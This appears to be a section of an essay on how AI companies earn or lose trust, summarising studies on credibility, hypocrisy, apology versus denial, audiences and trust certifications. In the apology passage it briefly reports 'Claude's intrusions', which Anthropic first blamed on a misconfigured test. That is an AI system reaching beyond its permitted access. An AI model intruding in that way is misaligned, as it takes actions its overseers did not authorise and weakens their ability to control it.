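Speakers can gain credibility by arguing against their apparent interest. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal inferences about communicators and their effect on opinion change*, gave students a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Students found it more persuasive when they believed the candidate had a business background or was speaking to the company's supporters. When they believed an environmentalist had given the same speech to other environmentalists, they attributed it to his bias or to a wish to please the audience.

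The difficulty for a lab is that listeners must agree on what its interest is. In a Verasight poll, 43% said the companies' proposals mainly serve the companies, and these respondents would probably see even a warning of catastrophe as lobbying.

### Hypocrisy, apology and denial

Hypocrisy damages trust more than misconduct alone. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan and colleagues (2017) gave participants short stories about people who broke moral rules. Participants judged people more harshly for misconduct if they had previously condemned it. They judged these hypocrites more harshly even than people who had lied directly about their own behavior. The researchers argue that people who condemn others imply that they behave better themselves, so hypocrites gain a good reputation under false pretenses.

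Participants did not judge hypocrites negatively if the hypocrites had admitted to sometimes doing what they condemned. This suggests that a lab will lose less trust if it openly admits to taking part in a race it considers dangerous, as Anthropic does when it calls its strategy a calculated bet. Admitting this corrects a false impression of the lab's conduct but does not make the race safer.

The best way to regain trust after being suspected of wrongdoing depends on the accusation. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim and colleagues showed participants a video of a job interview with an accountant who had reportedly filed an incorrect tax return for a client. Some participants heard her accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and others heard her accused of breaking them on purpose. She then either apologized or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust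 than a denial when she was accused of incompetence, but less when she was accused of dishonesty.

The likely reason is that people forgive a mistake more easily than a lie, because they tend to assume that even competent people sometimes make mistakes but only dishonest people cheat. Someone who apologizes for incompetence is promising to improve, whereas someone who apologizes for dishonesty confirms what people suspected about their character.

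An organization under suspicion therefore has good reason to describe its failure as a mistake and apologize for it. Anthropic first blamed Claude's intrusions on a misconfigured test, and Amodei later said that mistakes by his team had made the company's draft bill go further than intended. The second explanation may well be true, but a dishonest lab would want to say the same thing, so outsiders should look for records that support it and give little weight to the wording of the apology.

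Kim and colleagues also varied what participants learned afterward. When later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty, participants trusted her more if she had apologized than if she had denied it. Denial is therefore risky for a lab whose internal messages may come out through a lawsuit, a subpoena or a former employee.

Changing the behavior can help more than explaining it. In a 2019 follow-up, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that climate communicators with large carbon footprints regained much of their credibility if they had since cut their energy use. A lab could similarly restore a safety commitment it had dropped and give an outside body the power to enforce it.

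All of these experiments asked people to judge a stranger from a short description. People who have followed a lab for years already have an opinion of it, so a single apology would probably change their view less.

### Different audiences

The groups that decide whether to believe an organization see different evidence:

| Audience | What it mainly sees |
|---|---|
| The public | Products, news and advertising |
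| Officials | Private briefings, lobbying, and sometimes confidential reports |
| Investors | Audited accounts and disclosures for which the company is legally liable |
| Job seekers | Interviews, contracts, and conversations with current and former staff |
| Technical experts | Test results and methods, which they can judge and sometimes repeat |

Expertise alone doesn't produce much more trust. When Pew surveyed AI experts in 2024, 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%. The experts' answers varied more by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company experts may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, or their jobs may influence their judgment. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

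Newcomers and experts can also react differently to the same argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the danger of human extinction from AI. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The survey measured belief in the danger rather than trust in anyone's motives, and it had no comparison group that skipped the event. Soares works for MIRI, which campaigns on this danger. Still, an organization that tests its message only on newcomers could easily overestimate how well it will persuade officials' technical advisers.

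Trust in AI companies also varies with income. In Morning Consult's May survey, the share of Americans earning over $100,000 who said AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly was 11 points higher than the share who said they couldn't. Among those earning under $50,000, it was 22 points lower. An AI executive who mostly meets well-paid people could greatly overestimate public trust.

In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry firm and told a random selection of potential applicants about its charitable work. These people were about 25% more likely to apply than those who weren't told. This helps explain why a mission statement is valuable to a lab even if customers ignore it, and it gives applicants a reason to ask former employees whether the statement is true.

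Investors mainly care whether a company will make money, so they can accept its account of its finances without believing that it wants to protect the public. Officials would be the most useful group to study because they can demand evidence that others never see, but no published experiment seems to have tested what makes them believe an AI company.

### Trust without trustworthiness, and the reverse

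Research on online shops has found that privacy seals can make customers trust a site more, but a seal is not necessarily a reliable sign of good conduct. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The sites paid for the seal, the standards were loose, and the worst sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. An AI safety certificate with the same weaknesses could also attract untrustworthy applicants.

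Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Some had a certified human adviser. The others had an AI adviser with no guarantee, a certificate from a reliable agency, or a mathematical proof that it would respect their investment preferences. A correct proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate or a test because it covers every possible input, but neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust. Participants cared more about whether their investment then made or lost money, although one good or bad result is very little evidence of an adviser's quality.

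Trust can vary widely between countries even when an organization's conduct is the same. Morning Consult found that the share of people who trusted ChatGPT exceeded the share who distrusted it by 80 percentage points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. OpenAI has the same board and safety framework in all three.
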